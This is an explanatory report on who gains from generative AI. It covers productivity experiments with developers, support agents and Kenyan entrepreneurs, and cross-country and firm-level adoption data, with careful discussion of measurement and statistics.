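# Who gains from generative AI: entrepreneurs and software developers across countries and skill levels

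## What does it mean for AI's productivity gains to be uneven?

AI's effect on productivity is uneven when its size, or even its direction, depends on who has the tool. Economists call this a heterogeneous treatment effect. Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text to predict the next word and can then write new text or code a piece at a time. Since the early 2020s, economists have tested whether people with such tools get more done. In most of the experiments they do, but the gains vary a great deal from person to person, and some people do worse.

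The people in these studies are mostly software developers, small business owners and office workers, and they use different tools. A coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, suggests code while a developer types, and the developer accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion. A coding agent does a whole programming task, such as fixing a reported bug, and returns the result for a person to review. An AI business adviser is a chatbot that answers an owner's questions about running the business, such as what to charge or how to advertise. Agents are the newest of these tools, and most experiments so far have tested chatbots or assistants.

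### What counts as getting more done

Productivity is what someone produces for a given amount of work. For a shop owner, researchers usually approximate it with revenue (everything customers pay) or profit (what is left after costs). Revenue can rise while the owner gets poorer, if the extra sales come from deep discounts. Profit is closer to what the owner cares about, but it varies a lot from month to month. Neither measure counts hours, so an owner who earns the same money in a shorter week looks no more productive.

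Many very small businesses keep no accounts, so researchers have to ask owners for the numbers. In *Measuring microenterprise profits*, de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2009) tested how accurate the answers are by asking owners how much firms like theirs understate sales and by sending assistants to observe the firms 15 or 16 times in a month. They concluded that owners underreport revenue by about 30%, and that asking directly for profit gives a more accurate answer than asking detailed questions about revenue and expenses. They also gave account books to randomly chosen firms, which changed reported revenue and expenses but not reported profit.

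That last result matters for AI advice because if a chatbot persuades an owner to start writing sales down, reported revenue may change even though the business hasn't. Underreporting alone is less of a problem because the percentage difference in revenue between owners with and without the adviser stays the same as long as both groups underreport by the same proportion.

Developers leave a much fuller record, because the systems that store their code log every change. A commit is one saved change to a project. A pull request is a bundle of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and, if they approve, merge into the project. Researchers count commits, count pull requests as a stand-in for finished tasks, or give everyone the same task and time them. Timing gives the cleanest comparison, but it needs tasks with a clear end, which tend to be small.

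Counts of developers' output are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in early 2020, according to *EngThrive* (2026), a paper on measuring developers' work, but few people would conclude that the start of the pandemic was good for software engineering. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026), a study of Copilot among developers with disabilities, measures activity by commits but warns that more commits of worse code are not a gain in productivity. Even a merged change may not work, so *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) includes failed automated checks alongside merges. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) rates the figures that AI tools generate about themselves, such as lines of code produced and suggestions accepted, as poor guides to whether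 speed, quality or stability improved. The better measures it lists include how long a change takes to reach users and how often changes fail.

Weekly counts miss some of what matters. For *Beyond the Commit*, Valentino and Talwalkar (2026) collected 2,989 survey responses from developers at the bank BNY Mellon and interviewed 11 people in depth. The survey answers conflicted on whether AI tools were useful, and interviewees raised factors that change slowly, such as technical expertise and a sense of ownership over the code.

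Developers spend only about 15% of the average day writing new code, according to *EngThrive*. A tool that halved that time would free roughly 7% of the day, so a tool can greatly speed up a timed exercise and still raise total output only slightly.

People's own estimates of the time AI saves them can also be unreliable. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft their notes. Of these, 86.5% believed they now spent less time on documentation, but overall, their beliefs were unrelated to the measured change.

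### Averages and the people behind them

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a poor test of the tool, because early users may be more organised or ambitious and might have pulled ahead anyway. In a field experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly selecting people to receive a tool or training in their real work, then comparing them with a control group that goes without. Because selection is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their mean outcomes is the average effect of the tool or training.

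To find out who gains, researchers group people or firms by baseline performance, meaning how well each was doing before the study began. They then compare weak performers who have the AI tool with weak performers who don't, and do the same for strong performers. The control group is essential because baseline performance is partly luck. A shop that has just had a terrible month will usually do better the next month even without AI, and without a control group researchers would attribute that recovery to the tool.

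Comparing many groups within a sample can produce differences that are due to chance. If there are no real differences, twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. J-PAL's *Data analysis*, a guide from a research network that specialises in randomised evaluations, recommends choosing the groups in advance, so that each has enough people to detect a difference. A pattern is also more trustworthy if researchers planned to look for it than if they noticed it afterwards.

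People also differ in whether they use the tool at all. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial in early 2024 with 5,940 recently hired customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. About half, chosen at random, were given an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions during their chats with customers. They could send, edit or ignore the suggested text. Of these agents, 17.9% never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat. On an average day, an agent used it in about 29% of chats.

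In the trial, access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% (the intention-to-treat effect), and using it cut that time by 27.6% (the local average treatment effect). The second estimate is roughly the first divided by 0.287, the share of chats in which access led to use. This calculation is valid only if access has no effect on agents who don't use the assistant. Ni and colleagues tested this among agents who never used it and found no significant effect on the main outcomes.

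The larger number applies only to people whom the offer persuaded to use the tool, so it doesn't show how the tool would have affected those who didn't take it up. For a company deciding whether to buy a tool for everyone, the effect of the offer is the better forecast, since some of its staff will ignore the tool too. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* reports that in one large company trial, only 44% of the developers who received a coding tool had adopted it after 29 weeks.

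In the Alibaba trial, AI access raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on average on a five-point scale, but the effect varied widely with agents' earlier ratings. Agents in the lowest fifth gained 0.81 points, while those in the highest fifth lost 0.28. The top agents' customers also came back slightly more often with the same problem.

### Two invented examples

The figures here are made up to show the arithmetic. Suppose a town has two equally large groups of shop owners. Low performers earn 100 a week and high performers earn 400, so the mean is 250 and the ratio between the groups is 4. Everyone gets an AI adviser. Low performers' earnings then fall 8% to 92, while high performers' earnings rise 15% to 460. The mean is now 276, up about 10%, and the ratio is 5.

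The adviser looks like a success if only the mean is reported, but half of the owners are worse off. The size of the average gain also depends on how it is calculated. Averaging the percentage changes, which counts every owner equally, gives a gain of 3.5%. Averaging the money gives 10%, because the same percentage change is a larger sum for an owner who started with more.

Economists say the gap between weaker and stronger performers is widening when it grows, as it does here, and narrowing when it shrinks. Narrowing is not necessarily good. If the two percentages were swapped, the low performers would rise to 115 and the high performers would fall to 368. The ratio would shrink to 3.2, but the mean would also fall, to 241.5, leaving the town as a whole poorer.

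In the second invented example, there are two countries, and in both, people who use AI produce 20% more. In the first country 40% of people use it, and in the second 5% do. Average output therefore rises by 8% in the first country and 1% in the second. If the two started with the same average output, the first is now about 7% ahead.

This gap comes entirely from adoption, which is whether someone uses AI at all. An experiment that hands out the tool for free wouldn't detect it, because the tool works equally well in both places. In reality, people would also differ in how intensively they use AI. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy an email probably wouldn't gain the same 20% as someone who gives it demanding work all day. Adoption also differs from exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or assist. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, an analysis of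 a nationally representative survey of workers, found that exposure explains only some of the variation in who uses AI, and that fewer than half of workers in most occupations used it.

The example also assumes that no one loses when one person gains. A shop that wins customers with better AI-written advertising may be taking them from the shop next door, in which case the country gains less than the shop's owner does.

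### What the early studies led people to expect

Before generative AI, studies usually found that computers at work favoured people with more skill and education. The first large studies of generative AI suggested the opposite.

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American seller of business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat. The company introduced an assistant, mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021, that suggested replies in real time. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and the company had trained it to favour the habits of its best agents.

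This was a gradual rollout rather than a field experiment, and managers chose who went first. They tended to choose stronger agents, who were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent with their own earlier record and with agents who did not have the assistant yet. Access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% (14% in a 2023 draft). The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New staff also caught up faster. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

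A more tightly controlled writing experiment in early 2023 produced similar results. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, paid 453 college-educated professionals to do two short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 80% of that group went on to use it. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Compared with the control group, those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time and their work was 18% better.

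Noy and Zhang also give their results in standard deviations (s.d.), which measure how spread out a set of outcomes is. This unit lets readers compare effects on outcomes with different scales, such as minutes, essay grades and shop profits. In the writing experiment, the control group took 27 minutes on average. ChatGPT saved 11 minutes, or 0.75 s.d., so one standard deviation was about 15 minutes. Grades rose by 0.45 s.d. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and a gain of 0.2 s.d. moves someone from the middle to about the 58th percentile.

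The weaker writers accounted for most of that rise. People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while people with high grades kept their level and finished sooner. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group but 0.14 in the group with ChatGPT, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The gap closed largely because most participants handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. Their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output.

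Together, these studies suggest that AI helps the weakest performers most, but they used tools several generations old and covered a narrow range of work. Noy and Zhang note that their tasks were short and self-contained and needed no inside knowledge of a particular company. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments that followed and found that more than 70% used simple, well-defined tasks. Novices do tend to gain more on such tasks, but the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. Running a business is highly complex, and *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya did worse when given an AI adviser.

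## Who uses generative AI, and how far do countries differ?

How much people gain from generative AI depends first on whether they use it, and very few people in the poorest countries do. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries such as Mexico, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries such as India, and 0.7% in low-income countries such as Malawi. The World Bank defines these four groups by national income per person. An internet user in the richest group was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in the poorest. These figures exclude people who are offline, so the gap is wider when measured across whole populations.

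These figures come from the analytics company Semrush, which estimates how many distinct IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, visit ChatGPT's website. Someone who opens the site on a phone, a home laptop and an office computer can count as three users, and that probably happens most in rich countries. In poorer countries, Semrush may count too few users, because mobile networks often put many customers behind one address. Both errors exaggerate the gap. But even if Semrush counted every user in rich countries twice and missed half of those in poor ones, the true gap would still be about ninefold.

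China is a bigger problem for these figures because the data severely undercount its traffic. It has a large share of the people in the upper-middle-income group, so the group's figure of 5.8% is too low. The figures also cover only ChatGPT, so they leave out people who use DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, or the assistant that Meta builds into WhatsApp.

### How much of the gap comes from the work people do

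Farmers and bricklayers have fewer uses for a chatbot than accountants do, and accountants make up a smaller share of workers in poorer countries. Researchers measure an occupation's exposure to AI by breaking it into tasks, having experts or a language model rate whether AI could do or help with each task, and combining the ratings. In one widely used version, raters judge whether a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without making the work worse.

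Ratings of this kind for 137 countries show that exposure is about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones. If people used ChatGPT in proportion to their exposure, its use would differ about threefold between the two groups. The actual difference is 36-fold, so everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 12. On a logarithmic scale, which suits causes whose effects multiply, exposure accounts for roughly 31% of the gap.

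That split is rough. One global index takes its list of tasks from Polish data, and a clerk in Warsaw probably spends more of the day at a computer than a clerk in Malawi. If so, the ratings overstate exposure in poor countries, and exposure explains more than 31% of the gap. People also use ChatGPT at home for things that occupational ratings don't cover. Still, even after the harshest correction to the traffic data, exposure would have to differ at least ninefold to explain the whole gap.

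### What firms use

Counts of ChatGPT visitors don't show whether people use it for business. In 2026 the World Bank asked firms about this directly, surveying 3,813 in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States. All were formal businesses in manufacturing, construction or services, with at least five workers. The averages for the six developing countries weight each country equally.

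| Share of firms using AI, 2026 | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, all firms | 34% | 20% |
| Agents or process automation, all firms | 24% | 10% |
| Chatbots, 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| Agents or process automation, 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| Chatbots, 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| Agents or process automation, 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

American firms are 1.7 times as likely to use a chatbot and 2.4 times as likely to use agents or automate a process with AI. Most of that difference comes from larger firms. Among firms with 20 or more workers, American firms are three times as likely to use agents or automation. Among small firms, the gap in chatbot use is only seven percentage points, which is close to what chance could produce with so few American firms in the sample.

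The World Bank also combined several answers into an index of how sophisticated firms' use of AI is. The index covers several measures, including whether a firm uses agents, uses AI for advanced tasks such as coding or across several business functions, and customises its tools. Large American firms score 100 by definition. The gap between the United States and the six countries was 13 points among small firms and 48 points among larger ones.

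A lack of ordinary software doesn't explain this, because the gap in websites, messaging apps and standard business programs such as spreadsheets was only three points for small firms and six for larger ones. Even firms with very little technology can start using a chatbot. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their records mainly by hand were using some form of AI, mostly chatbots on a phone.

The survey leaves out most workers in the countries where AI use is lowest. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people and more than half work for themselves. None of the six countries is in the low-income group. Street traders and family farms probably use AI less than the formal firms in the table, so the gap between countries is likely to be larger across whole economies than among these firms.

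### The newest country figures

The most frequent estimates of individual use come from Microsoft, which reports the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a given period. Microsoft observes AI use on some devices through its own software, then scales the numbers up to the whole population, correcting for how many people have computers and how many use AI on their phones. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which covers 147 economies.

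Microsoft put the global AI adoption rate among working-age people at 18.8% for April to June 2026, according to a September report by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. Ireland, France and Norway were just under 50%, Britain was at 43.7%, and Thailand was at 13.4%. The United States ranked 21st with 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same release. South Africa ranked 46th in the first quarter with 23.1%, according to the news site IT-Online.

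AI use is generally higher in rich countries, but it also varies widely among them. France's rate is twice Japan's 24.7% and about 1.5 times that of the United States, even though the United States has a higher income per person and is home to most of the best-known AI companies. A shortage of electricity or money doesn't explain the gap between France and Japan.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes an index that compares a country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Across countries, a 1% higher GDP per person went with a 0.7% higher index. By that rule, a country with ten times the GDP per person of another would use Claude about five times as much per working-age person.

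A comparison of countries at one moment can't show whether higher income itself causes this pattern, because richer countries also tend to have faster internet, more office work, more schooling and wider use of English. Anthropic suggests that internet connections and economies built on knowledge work explain much of the pattern.

### Is the gap closing?

Microsoft divides countries into a Global North of wealthy industrial countries, such as the United States, South Korea and New Zealand, and a Global South of developing countries, including most of Africa and Latin America. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives AI usage rates for both groups over three periods, and RYT9 reports the latest figures.

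| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Adoption has grown at nearly the same proportional rate in the North and the South over the whole period. Because the South started from a much lower level, the gap in percentage points has widened by more than a quarter, while the ratio between the two rates has barely moved. Microsoft describes adoption in the North as growing more than twice as fast as in the South, which is true in percentage points, since the North gained 2.8 points in the first quarter of 2026 and the South 1.3. In proportional terms, the North's rate rose by 11% that quarter and the South's by 9%, and in the second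 quarter the South grew slightly faster.

Microsoft's figures imply that about four fifths of the world's working-age population live in the Global South. Only 16.2% of them use generative AI, a much lower share than in richer countries, but they make up roughly two thirds of all users and accounted for about 70% of new users in the second quarter of 2026.

In September 2025 OpenAI reported, based on its account data, that ChatGPT adoption had been growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. The gap in use, measured in percentage points, could still be widening. If use in a poor country triples from 0.7% to 2.1%, it gains 1.4 points. If use in a rich country rises from 25% to 32%, it gains seven points, even though its growth rate is far lower.

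Convergence is clearer within the United States. Anthropic (2026), using data from November 2025, found that Claude use had become more even across the states, and that if the trend continued, use per person would be equal in two to five years. It found no such convergence between countries. States share a language, a currency and a labour market, and workers in lagging states can pick up habits from leading ones fairly easily.

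There is also no sign that the gap in intensity is closing. The World Bank's firm survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show a trend, but it shows larger gaps for agents than for chatbots. A country could catch up in the share of people who have tried AI and still fall behind in demanding uses.

The September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that programming makes up a larger share of Claude use in countries with low adoption. It was more than half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. After adjusting for the mix of tasks, people in low-adoption countries were also more likely to hand Claude a complete task, while those in high-adoption countries more often worked through a task with it or used it to learn.

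Averages per user are a poor guide to a country where most people aren't users, so they don't show that the typical worker in India uses AI more intensively than the typical worker in France. Where few people use a tool, those few tend to be specialists. India is among the five countries with the highest total use of Claude, and it has a very large software industry. As a tool spreads, teachers and salespeople join the programmers, and the average use becomes less technical.

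### Why people in poorer countries use it less

Using generative AI requires electricity and an internet connection. Microsoft estimates that 98.1% of people in the Global North and 88.9% in the Global South have electricity, and that 90.1% and 65.7%, respectively, use the internet. Dividing the AI usage rates for early 2026 by the shares of people online gives a rough estimate that 30.5% of internet users in the North and 23.4% in the South use AI. This narrows the gap from 12.1 points to 7.1, so internet access appears to account for a good part of it.

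The test has two weaknesses. Microsoft uses internet access as an input when it estimates AI use, so the test partly assumes its result. And the people who are still offline are probably poorer and less educated than those online, so they wouldn't immediately use AI at the same rate if they were connected. Electricity seems to matter less on average, since nearly nine in ten people in the South have it, but that figure doesn't measure how often the power goes out. Electricity can still be decisive for the countries at the bottom. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

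Connection alone can't explain the ChatGPT figures. They compare internet users only, and the share in low-income countries was still 0.7%.

In the developing countries that the World Bank surveyed, under a third of workers in formal firms used a computer every day. A phone is enough to ask a chatbot how to word an advertisement, but it is hard to build a spreadsheet model or supervise a coding agent on one. A shortage of computers may therefore do more to keep people from using AI intensively than to keep them from using it at all. That would fit the survey's pattern of moderate gaps in chatbot use and larger gaps in automation, though the survey doesn't test the link.

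Language models learn mostly from internet text, and little of it is in languages such as Chichewa or Lao. Microsoft found lower AI adoption in countries where such languages dominate, including Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. Other differences between countries, such as schooling, could still explain the gap.

Adoption rose in South Korea and Japan as models improved in Korean and Japanese. South Korea's rate rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. In Japan, adoption rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English in 2023. GPT-4o narrowed the gap to nine points, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder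 version of the test.

Microsoft attributes part of Asia's growth to these improvements, which seems plausible. But the same models also got better at everything else, and Japan introduced national AI policies in the same period. The clearest test would compare countries whose languages the models now handle much better with similar countries whose languages they handle only slightly better. South Korea and Japan are also rich and highly connected, so many people there could start using a chatbot soon after it improved in their language. Improvements in Chichewa might raise use more slowly, because many of its speakers lack laptops and fast internet.

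**Skills.** Microsoft estimates that 70.1% of people in the Global North and 48.2% in the Global South have basic digital skills. People who can't search for information online are unlikely to get much from a chatbot. Trials with firms give more direct evidence because they change what people know and then measure whether use changes. In Czechia, a programme that combined training, learning from peers and exposure to various AI tools raised adoption within firms by 26%. Among start-ups in several countries, telling founders how other firms had used AI successfully raised adoption by 44%. Some firms seem to hold back because they don't know what the tools are good for, and fixing that costs less than supplying electricity where it is missing.

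**Management.** In the six developing countries, firms with above-average management practices, such as tracking performance and setting targets, were about 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than other firms in the same country and sector. Exporters, innovative firms and firms with higher output per worker also tended to use AI more, or in more advanced ways. These are associations, so well-managed firms may adopt AI because of their management or because they are profitable enough to experiment. Still, the pattern suggests that, without intervention, AI will go first to firms that were already doing well.

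Many chatbots have free versions, which helps explain why a Nigerian firm with paper records can use one. A paid subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is a small expense for an American office worker but almost a quarter of annual output per person in a country where that figure is $1,000. Microsoft found that the gap in adoption widens sharply among countries where GDP per person is below $20,000. Price may be one reason, but poorer countries also face most of the other obstacles to adoption.

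The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as constraints across the developing regions. It recommends "small AI", cheap tools that do one task and suit local languages and needs, over attempts to build the most advanced models. This advice follows from the evidence on why use differs between countries, since a shortage of computers and connections would limit the use of a frontier model in Malawi whether it was made there or in California.

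### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of the number of people who use generative AI differ by a factor of about three. The World Bank's *Making AI work*, published in June 2026, estimates that over 3 billion people use it each month. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 use it, which is about one billion people.

Age limits can't account for a difference this large. Double counting is a more likely cause. Someone who uses ChatGPT, Gemini and an image generator in the same month is one person in a survey but can be three visitors in a total that adds up traffic to different services. Microsoft's method, by contrast, can't observe many phones and computers and has to infer what happens on them. In countries where most people go online only by phone, its estimates depend mostly on that inference.

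China is hard to count by any of these methods. Chinese people mostly use domestic chatbots, such as Baidu's Ernie Bot, so web traffic to ChatGPT captures almost none of their use. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so its comparisons leave the country out. Microsoft's estimates include China, but Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes them, warns that coverage is limited in parts of the country, as well as in Russia and Iran. Russia and Iran were both among the 15 economies where use grew fastest in Microsoft's figures for early 2026. That growth may be real, but the data behind it are among the most limited in the set.

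The estimated gap depends heavily on the figure for China, which has more than a billion people. If Microsoft's estimate for China were ten percentage points too low, the true rate for the Global South could be two or three points higher than reported, assuming Microsoft places China in that group. That would narrow the gap but not close it.

Anthropic's data show what people use AI for as well as how many use it, but Claude is one product with unusually many programmers among its users. A country can appear to use little AI because its people prefer ChatGPT. The January 2026 edition describes uneven use around the world as "well-explained by GDP per capita", but that finding is about Claude and may not hold for AI as a whole.

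Surveys avoid these problems by asking people or firms directly, whatever product they use. But they are slow and expensive, and the answers depend on the wording. A shop owner who uses an AI feature inside an accounting app may not think of it as AI, and a manager may not know that staff use chatbots on their own phones. Both mistakes would make AI use look rarer than it is.

### Women and men

Most of these country figures combine men and women, so they don't show whether use differs by gender. Thailand's 13% rate, for example, is consistent with men and women using AI equally, or with men using it at three times the rate of women.

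OpenAI has estimated the gender split among ChatGPT's users from their first names, leaving out names common to both men and women. Among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025, so the early gender gap among users worldwide had apparently closed.

That average could hide large gaps in particular countries, because a majority of women in places with many users would outweigh a shortage of them in places with few. Names are also an uncertain guide to gender, and classifying them works less well in some languages than others. The figure counts people who use ChatGPT, so it can't show whether women and men use it equally often or for equally demanding work. Women who run small shops may also have less access to a phone or an internet connection than men do, and those without access would be missing from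 the count.

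## Does an AI adviser help small-business owners earn more?

The best evidence so far suggests that an AI adviser doesn't noticeably raise small-business owners' earnings on average. In a 2023 field experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke, Solène Delecourt, David Holtz and Rembrand Koning gave about half of 640 owners a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They published the results in *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Owners whose businesses were already doing well may have gained, but those whose businesses were doing badly lost money.

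The loss was surprising because the weakest performers had gained most in the customer-support and writing experiments of the same period. But in those studies someone else set the task, whereas a shop owner has to decide what to ask about and which suggestions to try, and pays for the mistakes. In their 2025 review of the experiments, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted only two field experiments on work they classed as complex, including this one.

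### How the trial worked

The fullest account is a working paper by Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They worked with the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organisation, to recruit business owners through Facebook ads from May 2023. The ads offered a short paid survey and mentioned neither AI nor business advice, so they shouldn't have especially attracted people keen on AI. Respondents had to pass basic attention checks and complete three surveys over about three months before the trial began.

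The owners in the sample ran fast-food outlets, poultry farms, clothes shops and cybercafés, among other businesses. The median owner was 26, had been in business for a year and had a college degree. About a third were women. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom to about $340 near the top.

After the third survey, the researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to get the adviser and 318 to a control group, balancing the groups on gender and past performance. Owners could use the adviser for free and without limits through WhatsApp, which nearly 90% of Kenyans use. Building it took four months, including tests with Kenyan business owners.

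Most of that work went into the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer a model gives. Otis and colleagues print it in full in the online appendix to the published paper. It tells GPT-4 to act as a business mentor for Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources. For each question, the model was supposed to learn about the business and then offer three to five numbered strategies, with the benefits of each and the steps to carry it out. An owner could type a number to hear more about that strategy. The model was also told to use simple English, stick to business and avoid costly or high-tech solutions. With these instructions, GPT-4 would suggest that a chicken farmer ask friends and family for money or start a *chama*, an informal savings group, whereas without them it might suggest raising venture capital.

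Owners in the AI group also got a five-minute online introduction. The researchers told them that they would be texting with a machine, that its advice might be wrong or unhelpful, and that they should think carefully about which suggestions to act on. Some owners later acted on bad advice despite this warning. The researchers also encouraged owners to give details. For example, a farmer should describe the crops, the size of the plot and the drought, not just ask how to make more money.

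The control group got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, along with regular reminders to read them. People who receive any kind of help may think harder about their business or report better numbers to please whoever helped them, so the researchers gave both groups something to even this out. They didn't expect the guides to work, because earlier studies had found that owners rarely read such material. Only one of the 640 owners ever mentioned a guide when describing changes to their business, so the trial in effect compared an AI adviser with very little help.

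Four follow-up surveys ran from September to early November 2023, and 97% of owners completed all of them, so dropouts can't have changed the results much. Each survey asked for revenue and profit over the past 7 days and 30 days, with zeros for owners whose businesses had closed. The researchers combined the four answers into one performance index, measured in standard deviations.

The researchers registered their analysis plan on 21 August 2023, before the follow-up surveys. They committed to testing whether the effect differed between owners above and below the median on past performance, between men and women, and between regular ChatGPT users and everyone else. Limiting the tests to a short list chosen before they saw the results makes a chance finding less likely.

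### What happened to revenue and profit

Across all owners, those given access to the adviser performed 0.05 standard deviations better on average than those without it. If the adviser had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 36% of the time (p = 0.36). The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations.

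Splitting the owners by past performance gives a different picture:

| Group | Effect of the adviser | p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 s.d. | 0.36 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Low performers (below the median) | −0.09 s.d. | 0.007 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| High performers (above the median) | +0.19 s.d. | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference between the two | 0.27 s.d. | 0.013 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

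The average effect of 0.05 standard deviations is the midpoint of a loss of 0.09 and a gain of 0.19. One standard deviation of monthly profit in the control group was about 28,000 Kenyan shillings, so the loss was roughly 2,500 shillings ($15) a month and the gain roughly 5,300 shillings ($33).

Mean monthly profit also rose in the control group, which did not have the adviser, from about 20,100 shillings before the trial to 25,700 afterwards. Most of these businesses were young, and young businesses that survive tend to grow.

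Otis and colleagues translate the effects into a loss of about 8% for low performers and a gain of about 15% for high performers. The two percentages have the same ratio as the effects in standard deviations, which implies that the researchers converted both using the same base. If that base was the average owner's earnings, the loss would be more than 8% of what low performers earned, since they earn less than average, and the gain would be less than 15% of what high performers earned, since they earn more.

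The published abstract is more cautious. It reports a difference of over 0.20 s.d. between the groups, with low performers doing nearly 10% worse, while high performers "may have benefited by over 15%". The "may have" is appropriate because the interval for high performers includes zero.

The average result rules out anything close to the gains of 0.4 to 0.5 s.d. that some experiments with writing and customer support had found, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues put the average effect at a 3% to 4% rise in profits and revenue, and say that the study was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. In-person training programmes raise small firms' profits by about 10% on average and cost hundreds of dollars per owner, while the adviser cost a few dollars. An average gain of 3% would be a bargain at that price, though perhaps not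 for the half of owners who did worse with the adviser.

### How sturdy is the gap?

A few very successful businesses can dominate an average, so the researchers winsorised the data, replacing the most extreme values with a cut-off value. The main results use a cut-off at the 99th percentile. With a stricter cut-off at the 95th percentile, the gain for high performers shrinks from 0.19 to about 0.10 s.d. and is no longer statistically significant. The loss for low performers grows to about 0.13 s.d., and the difference between the groups is 0.23 s.d., which is still significant.

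So the loss among low performers is better supported than the gain among high performers, which depends quite heavily on a few owners with large incomes. The researchers respond that the whole distribution of outcomes for high performers shifts upwards, which a handful of outliers couldn't produce. That is a reasonable argument that the effect on high performers is positive, but its size is still very uncertain.

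The evidence for the gap is weakest when the index uses a transformation much like a logarithm, which counts a rise from 5,000 to 6,000 shillings about as much as a rise from 50,000 to 60,000. The estimates still point the same way, with low performers about 0.10 s.d. worse off and high performers about 0.05 s.d. better off, but neither effect is significant, nor is the difference between them. The analysis plan listed four versions of the index. The gap is significant in the two that use plain shillings but not in the two that use the transformation.

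Otis and colleagues give two reasons for preferring shillings. First, the transformation is very sensitive to zeros, and the roughly 1% of answers that were zero ended up more than five standard deviations below the mean. Second, because the study is about gaps between owners, they argue that differences in money are easier to interpret than proportional ones. The first reason is good. The second is less convincing, since the researchers and nearly everyone who cites them describe the results in percentages. The trial supports a growing gap in shillings. The gap probably also grows in proportional terms, but the trial doesn't show this.

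Two other checks supported the finding of a gap. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, the p-value for the difference was still only 0.02 to 0.03. They also used machine learning to sort owners by predicted benefit, based on the three characteristics in the analysis plan. The half predicted to benefit least lost 0.27 s.d., and the other half gained 0.35 s.d. High performers were far more common in the half that gained, while women and regular ChatGPT users were about equally common in both.

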